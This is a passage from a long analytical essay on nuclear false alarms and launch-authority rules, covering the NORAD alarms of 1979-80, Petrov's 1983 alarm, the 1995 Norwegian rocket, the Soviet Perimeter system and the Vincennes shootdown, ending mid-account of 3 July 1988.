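Investigators traced all three sets of false numbers to a 46-cent integrated circuit in the NORAD equipment that assembled messages to the other command posts. NORAD continuously sent these posts a filler message to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as the message NORAD would send in a real attack, with zeros for the number of missiles. The circuit began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200, and each command post saw different numbers at different times.

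Podvig points out that stray 2s can't explain the 6 missiles on 6 June or the 9,000 in May, and Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again. Whichever part broke, the filler was badly designed. It looked like an attack report with the numbers left at zero, so a small fault in the communications equipment could produce a properly formatted warning of an attack. If the filler had been unrelated to missiles, the same fault would more likely have produced gibberish.

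NORAD's own display received its data by another route. Its officers never saw the false numbers, so they could quickly rule out an attack, but they also could not see what they were sending to SAC. On 9 November the false attack had appeared on NORAD's screens too, which makes that failure the more dangerous kind, although it was over in a fifth of the time.

### Which night Brzezinski's telephone rang

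The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member who later ran the CIA and the Pentagon. His 1996 memoir, which the National Security Archive quotes, recounts what Brzezinski told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on the way. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the launch and to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the President, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

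The National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November. The hour of the call fits June, when the alarm ran from 2:25 to 2:58 a.m. The numbers also fit June better, because SAC's screen showed 200 missiles and then 2,020. Odom was certainly listening that night in June, since he wrote "I monitored the call last night" and added "eerie". June seems somewhat more likely, though Gates or Brzezinski may have merged the two alarms when retelling the story years later.

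The date of the call matters because a call in June would mean that the correction travelled up the chain of command more slowly than the alarm. Brzezinski would have been preparing to tell the President about an all-out attack on a night when, according to the senators, every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong.

### Actions on a display and actions on a conference

An alarm in March 1980 helps to separate the two kinds of trigger, because this time the missiles were real. Soviet forces launched them from the Kuril Islands area during training, and the zone in which one might land briefly included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom (1980), *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. on 14 March. The threat assessment conference convened at 9:32, and the national airborne command post began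 to roll in the same minute. The conference ended five minutes later, when officers had established that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

| Alarm | Highest conference | SAC's bomber force | Airborne command posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Threat Assessment | No change, according to Brown | The national one took off |
| 14 March 1980 | Threat Assessment | Readiness changed two minutes before the conference | The national one rolled as the conference convened |
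| 3 June 1980 | Threat Assessment | Engines started 22 minutes before the upgrade | The national one taxied on the first display and then stopped; the Pacific one took off after the upgrade |
| 6 June 1980 | Missile Display | Engines started | Neither moved |

SAC acted on what its displays showed. Its controller had predelegated authority to get the crews into their aircraft without a conference, and used it "even when the data is known to be ambiguous", as the Department of Defense told Carter. The threshold for starting engines was therefore close to zero. A low threshold is justified here because a false start wastes fuel and sleep, while a late one could mean losing the bombers on the ground to a missile from a nearby submarine. Hart and Goldwater called the move prudent for this reason, and stressed that getting bombers ready to escape is very different from sending them to attack.

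It is harder to defend on 6 June, because SAC knew by then that NORAD's equipment was producing false warnings. Another large number on the same display was hardly evidence of an attack. The threshold of "any indication" applied however unreliable the indication was, and SAC changed the rule soon afterwards.

Whether the airborne command posts moved depended mostly on the level of the conference, but the national command post was an exception on 3 June. According to a Defense Department fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown, its crew began emergency launch preparations at the first report of a large submarine attack. By the time the plane had taxied into position, the missiles had vanished from the Pentagon's display, and the senior watch officer told the crew to stay where they were. Because the plane had moved in response to a display, the change in that display gave the officer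 an obvious reason to stop it.

No such check applied to the Pacific aircraft. The fact sheet, written within a day or so of the alarm, describes it as launching "in response to the indications", but both Brown's later report and NORAD's chronology link the launch to the conference, and the timing supports them. The evidence for an attack weakened steadily between 2:25 and 2:49, yet the procedures called for more action, because the response depended on the type of conference the duty officer had convened.

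The two June alarms can't show the effect of the conference level on its own, because by 6 June everyone knew about the fault. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) roughly compares the two: the false data were nearly identical, but the second alarm led to a lower conference and no command post in the air. However, the national command post, which had taxied on 3 June in response to the display alone, didn't move at all on 6 June, so more had changed than the conference level.

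None of this required a change in the official threat level. Brzezinski (1980), in *Missile Warning Incident*, passed Carter a summary according to which there had been "no change in overall US defense posture" on 3 June. That was true in the sense that nobody had changed the DEFCON. But for half an hour, SAC's alarm rule and the level of the conference had determined what forces could do, so they had functioned as separate threat scales.

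### Whether people stopped the alarms

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had at no point been "close to unleashing nuclear war". The electronics had produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it", and only people could order any action in response. They credited the officers with noticing that no sensor had detected a missile, that the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and that command posts were seeing different attacks.

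Podvig, reviewing the same events, concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers could see from the satellites and radars that nothing was coming, yet they still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. He sees no good reason for a display conference on either day, let alone for the upgrade on 3 June. He thinks the officers followed their checklists anyway because planners had written them for an enemy who might attack at any minute, and such a checklist has no entry for a machine that the operator doesn't trust. He suggests that an AI-generated picture of the battle could be even harder to dismiss, since calling NORAD wouldn't help if NORAD didn't know how the system had produced it.

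This disagreement is partly about what counts as success. The senators looked for an irreversible mistake and found none, while Podvig looked at how long a correct judgment took to have any effect, and by that measure the record is poor. NORAD had the right answer within about three minutes, but standing everybody down took another thirty. If the 2:25 warning had been genuine, the first warheads would have landed before the conference ended.

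The senators were also uneasy that a false alarm could cause a real attack to be missed. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of stray data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

Podvig's conclusion is still a little too strong. On 3 October the duty officer decided to wait, even though the checklist called for escalation and a radar was reporting high confidence. Human judgment worked there as the senators said it did. The better objection to their verdict is that the alarms never tested human judgment under the hardest conditions. No missile attack conference took place, so no President had to judge a false warning within minutes, and the good record covers only reversible steps.

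### What a tense week might have changed

None of these alarms came during a military confrontation, so any claim about how officials would have responded in one is counterfactual. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have been jumpier and launched bombers "or worse" if there had been serious tension between Washington and Moscow, or if Soviet missile tests had been under way at the same time. In June 1980, officers dismissed the alarm even though relations were already bad, six months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. This is only weak evidence against Sagan, because tension that year was far lower than in a crisis where both sides expect war.

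SAC already started its bombers' engines for almost any alarm, so a crisis could hardly have made it quicker to do so. A crisis would have made it quicker to take the next step, which was to get the bombers into the air. Bombers can still turn back after takeoff, but the other side may see them.

A crisis might also have changed how officers interpreted the lack of missile detections by the sensors, which on 3 June was the best evidence against an attack. The crisis rule that Blair described, which counted an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack, wouldn't have applied, because the satellites and radars were working normally. However, an officer who half expects sabotage may doubt that they are. The senators showed a similar suspicion when they worried about stray data ahead of a real attack, and Podvig observes that officers trained to expect such a trick would find it harder to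 dismiss contradictory data as a fault.

The frequency of conferences gives a rough idea of how likely Sagan's coincidence of a fault with a missile test was. In the first half of 1980 there were about twelve routine display conferences a day. If they were spread evenly, the chance that at least one would fall within a 33-minute false alarm was about one in four. For conferences about possible threats, the chance was a little under one in a hundred. Most such coincidences would be harmless, because one flash of heat in Siberia doesn't look like 200 missiles off the coast. A training salvo like the one in March would have been much more confusing, because the satellites would have detected real launches while SAC's screen showed a false mass raid.

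Odom wanted less to depend on such judgments. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a memo he wrote to Brzezinski days after the June alarms, he compared the American nuclear war plan with the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted forces and a chain of command that could survive a large attack, so that the President could choose when to respond instead of having to respond within the five or ten minutes that NORAD's warning allowed. Ten minutes after the first alarm on the night of 3 June, SAC's screen had just gone from 200 missiles to 2,020, and the Pentagon had not yet convened its first conference.

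## Soviet warning and nuclear launch authority passed down in a crisis

Soviet planners had already chosen something close to what Odom wanted. In the late 1960s, rival missile designers fought over which weapons to build, and a government commission settled this "small civil war" in favour of a "deep second strike". The Soviet Union would absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate with whatever survived. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the command system that grew out of this decision. Podvig relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because hardly any Soviet documents about such incidents are public, so the Soviet account is less certain than the American one.

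Soviet planners considered launch-on-warning but rejected it because American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to disarm the Soviet Union, and Soviet radars would detect incoming missiles too late to leave much time for a decision. The Soviet military also expected a "period of tensions" before any nuclear war. According to Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, it was confident of having hours or days to raise the alert level of its forces. It therefore kept them less ready in peacetime than the United States kept its own, and Soviet bombers never flew patrols with nuclear weapons on board.

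### From an alarm to the preliminary command

In peacetime, the Soviet launch system was physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. Several things had to happen before it could.

An alarm from the warning satellites began at their control centre, Serpukhov-15, where a computer processed the data and graded the threat, for example as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". The alarm then went to the command post of the early-warning army, to the Air Defence Forces and finally to the General Staff, the top military command. Some alarms apparently reached the General Staff automatically, before the officers' assessments. If the General Staff judged an alarm valid, its duty officer would set up a conference call that probably included the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed to act, they would use portable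 terminals called Cheget to send the preliminary command.

The preliminary command switched on the network that carries launch orders but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, the leaders could decide not to retaliate. Gennady Khromov, whom Podvig interviewed in 2002, thought they might have assumed a single explosion was an accident and not responded.

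The preliminary command launched nothing, so the threshold for issuing it was what Podvig describes as "not prohibitively high". A low threshold made sense for the same reason as it did for starting American bomber engines. But the preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch by itself if it confirmed nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff. This predelegation meant that a step with a fairly low threshold also removed one of the barriers to a nuclear launch.

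Officers did not always obey orders that looked wrong. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. Only one, at division level, complied. Some accounts call this a mistaken preliminary command, but Podvig explains that it was an order to raise the alert level. Officers' disbelief could limit the effects of a false alarm, but a real order might have met with the same response.

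Two alarms reached the top without setting off the procedure for retaliation. At 9:08 on the morning of 13 January 1978, according to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, the radar unit near Irkutsk was showing a senior party official how its system worked. The unit's commander had put the combat computer into training mode without telling his superiors, and a simulated Chinese missile attack went out to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979, another computer processed the trajectory of an American missile used for calibration as if it were real.

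### Petrov's alarm, 26 September 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, the computer at Serpukhov-15 reported a missile launch from the United States. It soon reported four more, and the warning changed to "missile attack". The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, and his crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. According to Chatham House, readings from other satellites matched the warning, and the console gave it the highest reliability rating. This made Petrov more suspicious, because the system was not supposed to be capable of such certainty in those conditions.

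Operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors. Podvig reports that the picture did not confirm a launch, while Chatham House reports that bad weather prevented a visual check. A clear picture without missiles would be much stronger evidence of a false alarm than no usable picture. Petrov told the early-warning army's command post that the alarm was false, although he later put the odds at "50/50".

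He had several reasons. He did not expect an attack out of the blue, and he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles and more than one base. The satellite system had entered service only the previous December, and its operators knew it was unreliable. No radar had confirmed the launches either, but this should have counted for little in the first minutes. Forden, Podvig and Postol explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that missiles from the American interior would have come over the radars' horizon tens of minutes after the satellites reported them.

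If the odds really were even, calling the alarm false made sense only if reporting a false alarm was worse than missing a real attack. At Petrov's post, it probably was. The radars could still have detected a real attack before the warheads landed, and the Soviet Union did not plan to launch before then anyway.

The computer sent the alarm to the early-warning army automatically, and the alarm seems to have reached the General Staff the same way. Petrov added his judgment that it was false. In the popular version, which Kimball repeats, he instead defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. On his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig praises Petrov's judgment but denies that it averted a nuclear war. At least three levels of command above Petrov would have assessed the alarm, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised it as false. If none had,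 the General Staff and political leaders could at most have issued the preliminary command, and no missile would have left its silo without nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

Chatham House takes the more alarming view that the incident "could very easily have resulted in retaliation". This is hard to reconcile with its later remark that the Soviet posture was probably to launch under attack and not on warning. Podvig's argument is more convincing. If he is right about the posture, a launch required actual explosions, which five falsely detected missiles could not have produced.

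Podvig's confidence that someone higher up would have caught the error is less convincing. The officers above Petrov depended on the satellite crew for much of what they knew about the alarm, and Podvig writes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed it. He has found no evidence that the General Staff considered acting, but so few documents are available that this isn't strong evidence that it didn't. A confirmed alarm could plausibly have led to a preliminary command, which would have left the reserve command post waiting for two further conditions.

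It was also a tense month. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, after mistaking it for an American reconnaissance plane. Soviet intelligence had spent two years looking for signs of an American first strike. Petrov could still regard a surprise attack as implausible because Soviet officers expected an open crisis to come first, and this tension fell well short of one. In an open crisis he would not have had that reason to doubt the warning, though five missiles would still have been a strangely small attack.

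Petrov may not have been a typical duty officer. He was covering for a sick colleague and was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the system's main computer. A high-level commission later found that the software had mishandled the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Sunlight had reflected into the infrared sensors.

### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

The alarm in January 1995 came from a real rocket. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a Black Brant XII from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, which brought it into view of the Russian radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula.

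Forden and colleagues worked out why the radar's computer would have mistaken the rocket for a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The rocket's first two stages fell away below the radar's horizon. The third stage also burned out below the horizon, but it coasted up into view behind the rest of the rocket, much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then climbed at about the speed and height of a Trident's second stage, and the rocket shed its nosecone at about the same point as a Trident. Because of these similarities, a low-resolution radar could not distinguish the rocket from a Trident.

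The rocket crossed the path that land-based American missiles would take to Moscow, and a nuclear explosion there could have blinded the radars just before a larger strike. This made it a possible threat, even though a single missile flying away from Russia should not have looked like much of an attack. A Trident attack from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow within ten minutes of its first detection by radar. Russia had a full set of satellites watching the American missile fields, and these showed no launches. Forden and colleagues infer that this persuaded Russian leaders that no large attack was coming. The satellites could not watch the oceans in the same way, which may explain why the Russians reportedly kept tracking the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

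Nobody has established how far up the chain of command the alarm went. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his Cheget terminal to talk to the military leadership, and the 2000 article accepted that he took part directly in the decision. Podvig, who co-wrote it, had come to doubt this by 2025. He writes that no disinterested and knowledgeable source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and that some evidence suggests officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin a day later. A Russian news agency had also reported that missile defences shot the rocket down, but it withdrew the story about an hour later, and Russia had no missile defences in the region. Yeltsin's claim is weak evidence on its own, and the evidence for the radar's alarm is much stronger.

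Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the most likely explanation is that the notice never reached the radar's operators. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards. Even if Yeltsin did use the terminal, he and the generals could at most have issued the preliminary command under the standard procedure, and no account of the incident suggests that they did.

### How Perimeter would launch the missiles

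A country that waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates risks losing its leaders in the first one. The Soviet Union therefore built a backup system that could deliver a launch order after its leaders were dead. Westerners often call the system the Dead Hand or Perimeter, though Perimeter is strictly only the part that sends orders by rocket. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) pieced together how the system worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and run it, and US officials corroborated key details.

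1. The General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio bunker, probably the one at Chekhov, 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles, and it allows the bunker to act on its own.
2. Devices at the bunker monitor its communications with the General Staff and watch for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If communications break and the devices detect explosions, the equipment composes a launch order with the unlock codes. A buried low-frequency antenna transmits it to rocket sites as far as 600 miles away.
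4. Command rockets at those sites record the order and launch themselves. For about 30 minutes they fly over the missile fields, broadcasting it.
5. Nuclear missiles that receive the broadcast launch without any action by their crews.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in an exercise of this system. The first, a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site, relayed the launch order to the second, an SS-18 in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

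The system requires three conditions at once: activation, explosions and a loss of communications. This is much stricter than the American practice of accepting any two of three positive signs, one of which is high tension. But a single nuclear explosion near Moscow could meet the last two conditions by setting off the detectors and cutting the lines. Such an explosion might come from an accident or a single unauthorised missile, the case in which Khromov thought the leaders might hold back. Once the system is active and the leaders are out of contact, whoever is in the bunker must decide whether to hold back.

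How long the system would stay active therefore matters, and accounts differ. Blair describes the General Staff activating it in a nuclear crisis. Podvig (2026) writes in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that the preliminary command normally comes only after the warning system has detected a missile attack. A system activated for a 30-day crisis would be exposed to accidents for 1,440 times as long as one activated for a half-hour attack.

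### How much the duty officers decide

Blair wrote that a small team was needed only for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Podvig treats the crew's freedom to decide as unknown. He cites Soviet documents from the 1980s that discuss a fully automatic mode, which would be used only during a "threatening period" and with the adversary warned that it was on. The idea did not win enough support among Soviet leaders, and the documents indicate that the system had never operated in that mode. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

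The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a crew can have a formal role and still only follow a checklist once the right lights come on. Viktor Khalin, a retired Russian general who helped upgrade one of the reserve command posts after 2005, has written that the post can work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes, where "automated" means that an operator still turns the key. Podvig doubts that it matters much whether an officer or a circuit responds if the rule is to launch when a red light comes on.

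That is probably right for a crew deep inside a mountain with its communications gone, since it has little information to check the light against. It is less true if the crew can see how many explosions the sensors have detected, because an officer might hesitate after one explosion where a circuit would not. Officers at nearly thirty command centres disbelieved an automatic order in the 1970s, though they were at peace and could presumably telephone someone.

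Podvig worries more about automation earlier in the chain, where officers assess warning data and leaders issue the preliminary command. Computers already do much of that assessment, and he has the same doubts about the people involved as about the American officers of June 1980. His concern fits the Soviet record, in which every known false alarm began at that end of the system rather than in Perimeter.

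Khalin worked on Object 1335, a bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) uses Russian procurement records to document a huge upgrade there between 2018 and 2024, with more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. Podvig accepts the evidence of an upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated", because the unit's chronology shows that the bunker never stopped operating. He sees a well-protected command post as a normal part of any nuclear force. The records do not show whether Russia has changed the conditions for a launch.

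### Whether a guaranteed reply makes leaders more patient

Perimeter arguably makes war by mistake less likely. A leader who believes that retaliation will follow even if he is killed can wait to see whether the missiles are real instead of launching on the first warning. Without the backup, waiting might mean losing any chance to retaliate.

Some of the evidence supports this. Podvig finds that Soviet forces were not under pressure to "use them or lose them". According to the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that considers this sufficient can wait before launching, and the Soviet leaders did not begin to retaliate in any of the known false alarms.

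However, Perimeter itself had little to do with how those alarms ended. The alarms of 1978, 1979 and 1983 all came before the exercise that Blair describes, and officers dismissed them largely because they distrusted the equipment or did not expect a surprise attack. The patience came from the whole policy of riding out an attack, and a surviving command system was one part of that policy. There is also no record of a Soviet leader waiting during a serious warning because he trusted the backup, so the argument is plausible but untested.

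The backup also leaves some time pressure in place. Somebody still has to issue the preliminary command before the leadership is killed, so the hurried decision is whether to activate the system instead of whether to launch. This is an improvement because a mistaken activation kills nobody by itself. But that makes activation tempting, and Blair warned that the risk of an accidental launch "clearly increases in a nuclear crisis". Whether the backup is worthwhile depends mainly on how soon leaders activate it and how quickly they switch it off again. If they activate it only when warheads seem to be on the way, the benefit of letting leaders wait probably outweighs the added risk. The case is much weaker for a system that stays on throughout a long crisis.

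The effect on the United States was also limited, because the Soviet Union never explained the basic principles of its command system. An American planner who didn't know about the backup had no reason to expect Soviet leaders to be patient, or to think that the Soviet Union would still retaliate if they were killed. The proposal to announce the automatic mode in a crisis would have dealt with the second problem, but saying at such a time that a machine had taken over might easily have looked like preparation for war.

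### American predelegation and the interceptors of 1962

The United States dealt with the same problem mostly by giving authority to people. Blair calls this America's own doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". From the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, senior commanders could order nuclear retaliation in conditions much like Perimeter's, such as a loss of contact with the national leadership and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

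President Eisenhower began passing down launch authority in 1956, when he authorised the use of nuclear weapons in air defence. In May 1957 he approved a broader authorisation for attacks that left no time for a presidential decision. Detailed instructions to commanders followed in 1959. By 1968 the arrangements called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President was dead or missing during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. That October President Johnson approved a revision that allowed a limited response to a small or accidental nuclear attack and required a conventional response to a conventional attack.

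The revision reduced the damage that misclassifying an attack could do. Under the earlier arrangements, a commander who correctly recognised an attack but misjudged its size or origin could have started a war with a country that had done nothing. Unlike Perimeter, which had to be switched on, the American arrangement was always in force. It therefore did not depend on a leader acting in time, but the authority was also available when there was no crisis.

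In air defence, a higher threat level gave pilots direct control of nuclear weapons. When US forces went to DEFCON 3 during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Air Defense Command loaded interceptors with nuclear air-to-air weapons and dispersed many of them to other airfields. Planners expected saboteurs to strike before any Soviet nuclear attack. *Nuclear close calls* recounts that around midnight on 25 October, a guard at a command centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. Linked alarms went off across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a fault instead set off the klaxon that signalled nuclear-armed interceptors to take off.

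The crews had been told there would be no practice alerts, so they had every reason to think the war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. The intruder in Duluth turned out to be a bear. The crisis had contributed at every stage by making sabotage seem likely, putting the weapons on the aircraft, and ruling out a drill, which in a normal week would have been the obvious explanation for a klaxon at midnight.

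Two days later, interceptors armed with nuclear missiles took off from Alaska to protect an American reconnaissance plane that had strayed over Soviet territory. In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan observes that the pilots' discipline was the only remaining control on those weapons. Neither case involved an order to use nuclear weapons, but the pilots over Alaska could physically have fired one in a confused encounter, without the conference calls and codes required to launch long-range missiles.

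### Russian warning and conditional launch rules in 2026

Russia's current warning satellites, called Tundra, can probably detect missiles against the background of the Earth, which the older ones could not. The complete system should have ten satellites, but in March 2025 Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) counted three in operation, enough to cover the likely launch areas in the northern hemisphere, though perhaps not reliably. By late December, all but one had stopped making their usual orbital corrections, which suggested that only one still worked (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2025).

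Podvig partly withdrew this conclusion days later. Other analysts had noted that four satellites were keeping roughly to their positions and had all begun drifting west at the same time, which looked more like a planned manoeuvre than a series of failures. One analyst had also picked up radio activity consistent with normal operation. Podvig conceded in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) that he might have "jumped the gun", but said the orbits did not look entirely healthy. The number of working satellites could be from one to four, and Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* listed no newer count at the start of December 2026.

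It is unclear how much the decline of Russia's warning satellites matters. Forden and colleagues argued in 2000 that it made accidental war more likely, because in 1995 the satellites had given Russian leaders their best evidence that no attack was under way. Three years later Podvig argued that the decline posed no serious danger, since the military had never relied on early warning and could adjust its procedures. Russia had no warning satellites for almost four months in 2001, after a fire at their control centre, but a few uneventful months in a calm year are only slight evidence for Podvig's view. He also wrongly predicted that Russia would never rebuild a full radar network. By December 2016 his blog reported that new radars would leave no gaps in coverage.

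The disagreement is over whether Russia still waits for explosions before launching. A missing satellite would give it less time to prepare if it does, but could remove the evidence that would expose a radar error if Russia might launch on warning. In its 2020 nuclear doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles were heading for Russia or its allies. The 2024 version added the massive launch or take-off of air and space weapons, which could include aircraft as well as missiles. Podvig accepts that these texts allow for launch on warning but suspects they are mainly meant to make an attacker uncertain. The geography that made waiting attractive to the Soviet Union has not changed, and he thinks the basic procedures probably haven't either.

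Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) credits the absence of disaster in the Soviet record partly to a sensible command system and partly to the belief that an attack out of the blue was very unlikely. That belief would help an attacker who did strike without warning, and it offers no protection against a false alarm during a war.

North Korea has gone further on paper, with a September 2022 law under which a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system for its nuclear forces. The law doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer would carry out the strike. The condition doesn't require a nuclear explosion, or even a nuclear attack, so a conventional missile aimed at a headquarters, or a mistaken report of one, could meet it.

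## Looser rules and an assumed-hostile label: the Vincennes shootdown

No nuclear false alarm on record has led to a launch, but a false identification at sea led the American cruiser USS Vincennes to shoot down an airliner on 3 July 1988. The crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. They were working under rules that the United States had revised after the opposite error in May 1987, when the crew of the frigate USS Stark failed to recognise a real attack until the missiles hit.

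### From the Stark to "defend yourselves"

Both ships were in the Persian Gulf because of the Iran-Iraq War, in which each side attacked merchant shipping to hurt the other. In the nine months before the Stark attack, Iraqi pilots had flown about 330 missions against shipping and hit 40 ships, but never an American warship. Iraq was almost an ally. According to a 1988 U.S. Naval Institute article, the crews of American surveillance planes labelled Iraqi aircraft "strike support general" rather than "hostile".

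On the evening of 17 May 1987, one of these crews reported an Iraqi Mirage about 200 nautical miles from the Stark. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a thesis mainly about the Vincennes, recounts that when the Mirage was 43 miles away, a radar operator asked to send the standard radio warning. The officer in charge of the control room thought the pilot might turn away and told the operator to wait. Two minutes later the pilot turned towards the ship, and nobody in the control room noticed. Two minutes after that he fired the first of two missiles. The Stark's anti-missile gun was still on standby when that missile hit.

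The Navy's inquiry found that the existing rules would have let the Stark defend itself without taking the first hit. The Naval Institute article explains the delay by saying that authority "does not equal expectation". The Stark's superiors were worried about mines and about the embarrassment of shooting down a friendly Iraqi aircraft, and the crew had absorbed those priorities. Three days earlier, an aircraft had approached the USS Coontz in a similar way. The Coontz's crew radioed the pilot at 39 miles, turned the ship so that its weapons could fire at the aircraft, and put a missile on the launcher. The pilot never turned towards them, so nobody knows whether they would have fired.

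The day after the Stark attack, President Reagan ordered a higher state of alert. The White House warned Iran and Iraq that US ships would fire on aircraft flying in a pattern that indicated hostile intent, unless the pilots gave notice of their intentions (Reagan Library, 1987). The Harvard Crimson quotes Reagan as saying, "there is one order of battle. Defend yourselves." A news summary posted online by the Reagan Library (2025) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that captains now had more freedom to shoot down hostile aircraft "and ask questions later".

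Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the change more carefully in his comments on the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He wrote that the revised rules "clarified" captains' authority and emphasised that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Since the old rules had already allowed this, the revision probably mainly changed what captains thought their superiors wanted. In terms of the threshold rule, the strike on the Stark had raised the perceived harm of a missed attack.

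In April 1988, Reagan extended protection to neutral merchant ships after a mine badly damaged an American frigate and US and Iranian forces fought a day-long battle. This decision brought American warships close to Iranian gunboats more often. On 2 July, for example, the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery answered a distress call from a Danish ship and fired a warning shot at the boats attacking it.

By then the crews were expecting trouble. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield on the Strait of Hormuz that its air force shared with airliners, and intelligence reports warned of some unusual attack over the Fourth of July weekend. The crews' recent experience reinforced this expectation. In the month to 2 July, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

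At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area's control centre in Oman in a single week that July, and most were easy to recognise because they flew high and stayed away from Iran. The challenge figures were little help in judging a low aircraft climbing out of Bandar Abbas, where airliners were an ordinary sight. Yet a crew could easily conclude from those figures that an aircraft worth challenging was almost never an airliner.

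### Seven minutes on 3 July

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation and reconstructed the morning from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. At 9:45 a.m. Iranian time, the crew of the Vincennes's helicopter reported that Iranian gunboats had fired at them, and the ship headed for the boats at high speed. No merchant ship had asked for help, so the ship's captain, Will Rogers, relied on self-defence rather than the new rule about neutral shipping. When two boats turned towards the Vincennes and the Elmer Montgomery, Rogers took this as a sign of hostile intent. The regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, gave him permission to open fire, and the shooting began at 10:13.

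Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17, 27 minutes late, on a route to Dubai that crossed the battle. The Vincennes's radar detected it immediately, 47 miles away. As it crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy", or in Crowe's wording "unidentified assumed hostile". The operator applied this default label under a standing instruction, knowing only where the aircraft came from and which way it was going. The Department of Defense deleted the text of that instruction and nearly all the rules of engagement from the public version, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the label permitted.

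Civil and military aircraft both answer IFF queries in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 answered in Mode III throughout, with the code 6760. However, the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had set a separate query device to the distance of the runway as Flight 655 took off, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. The device did not follow the aircraft automatically, and atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that morning.

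The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice network. A colleague queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III, which didn't settle the matter because Iranian military aircraft used that mode too. A sailor checked the airline schedule and wrongly reported no such flight, a mistake Cox attributes partly to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure. An officer who saw the aircraft climbing jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody pursued the suggestion.

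The F-14 label soon appeared on the large display and in the ship's report to Less. Rogers proposed to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Less had no data link to check the identification himself.

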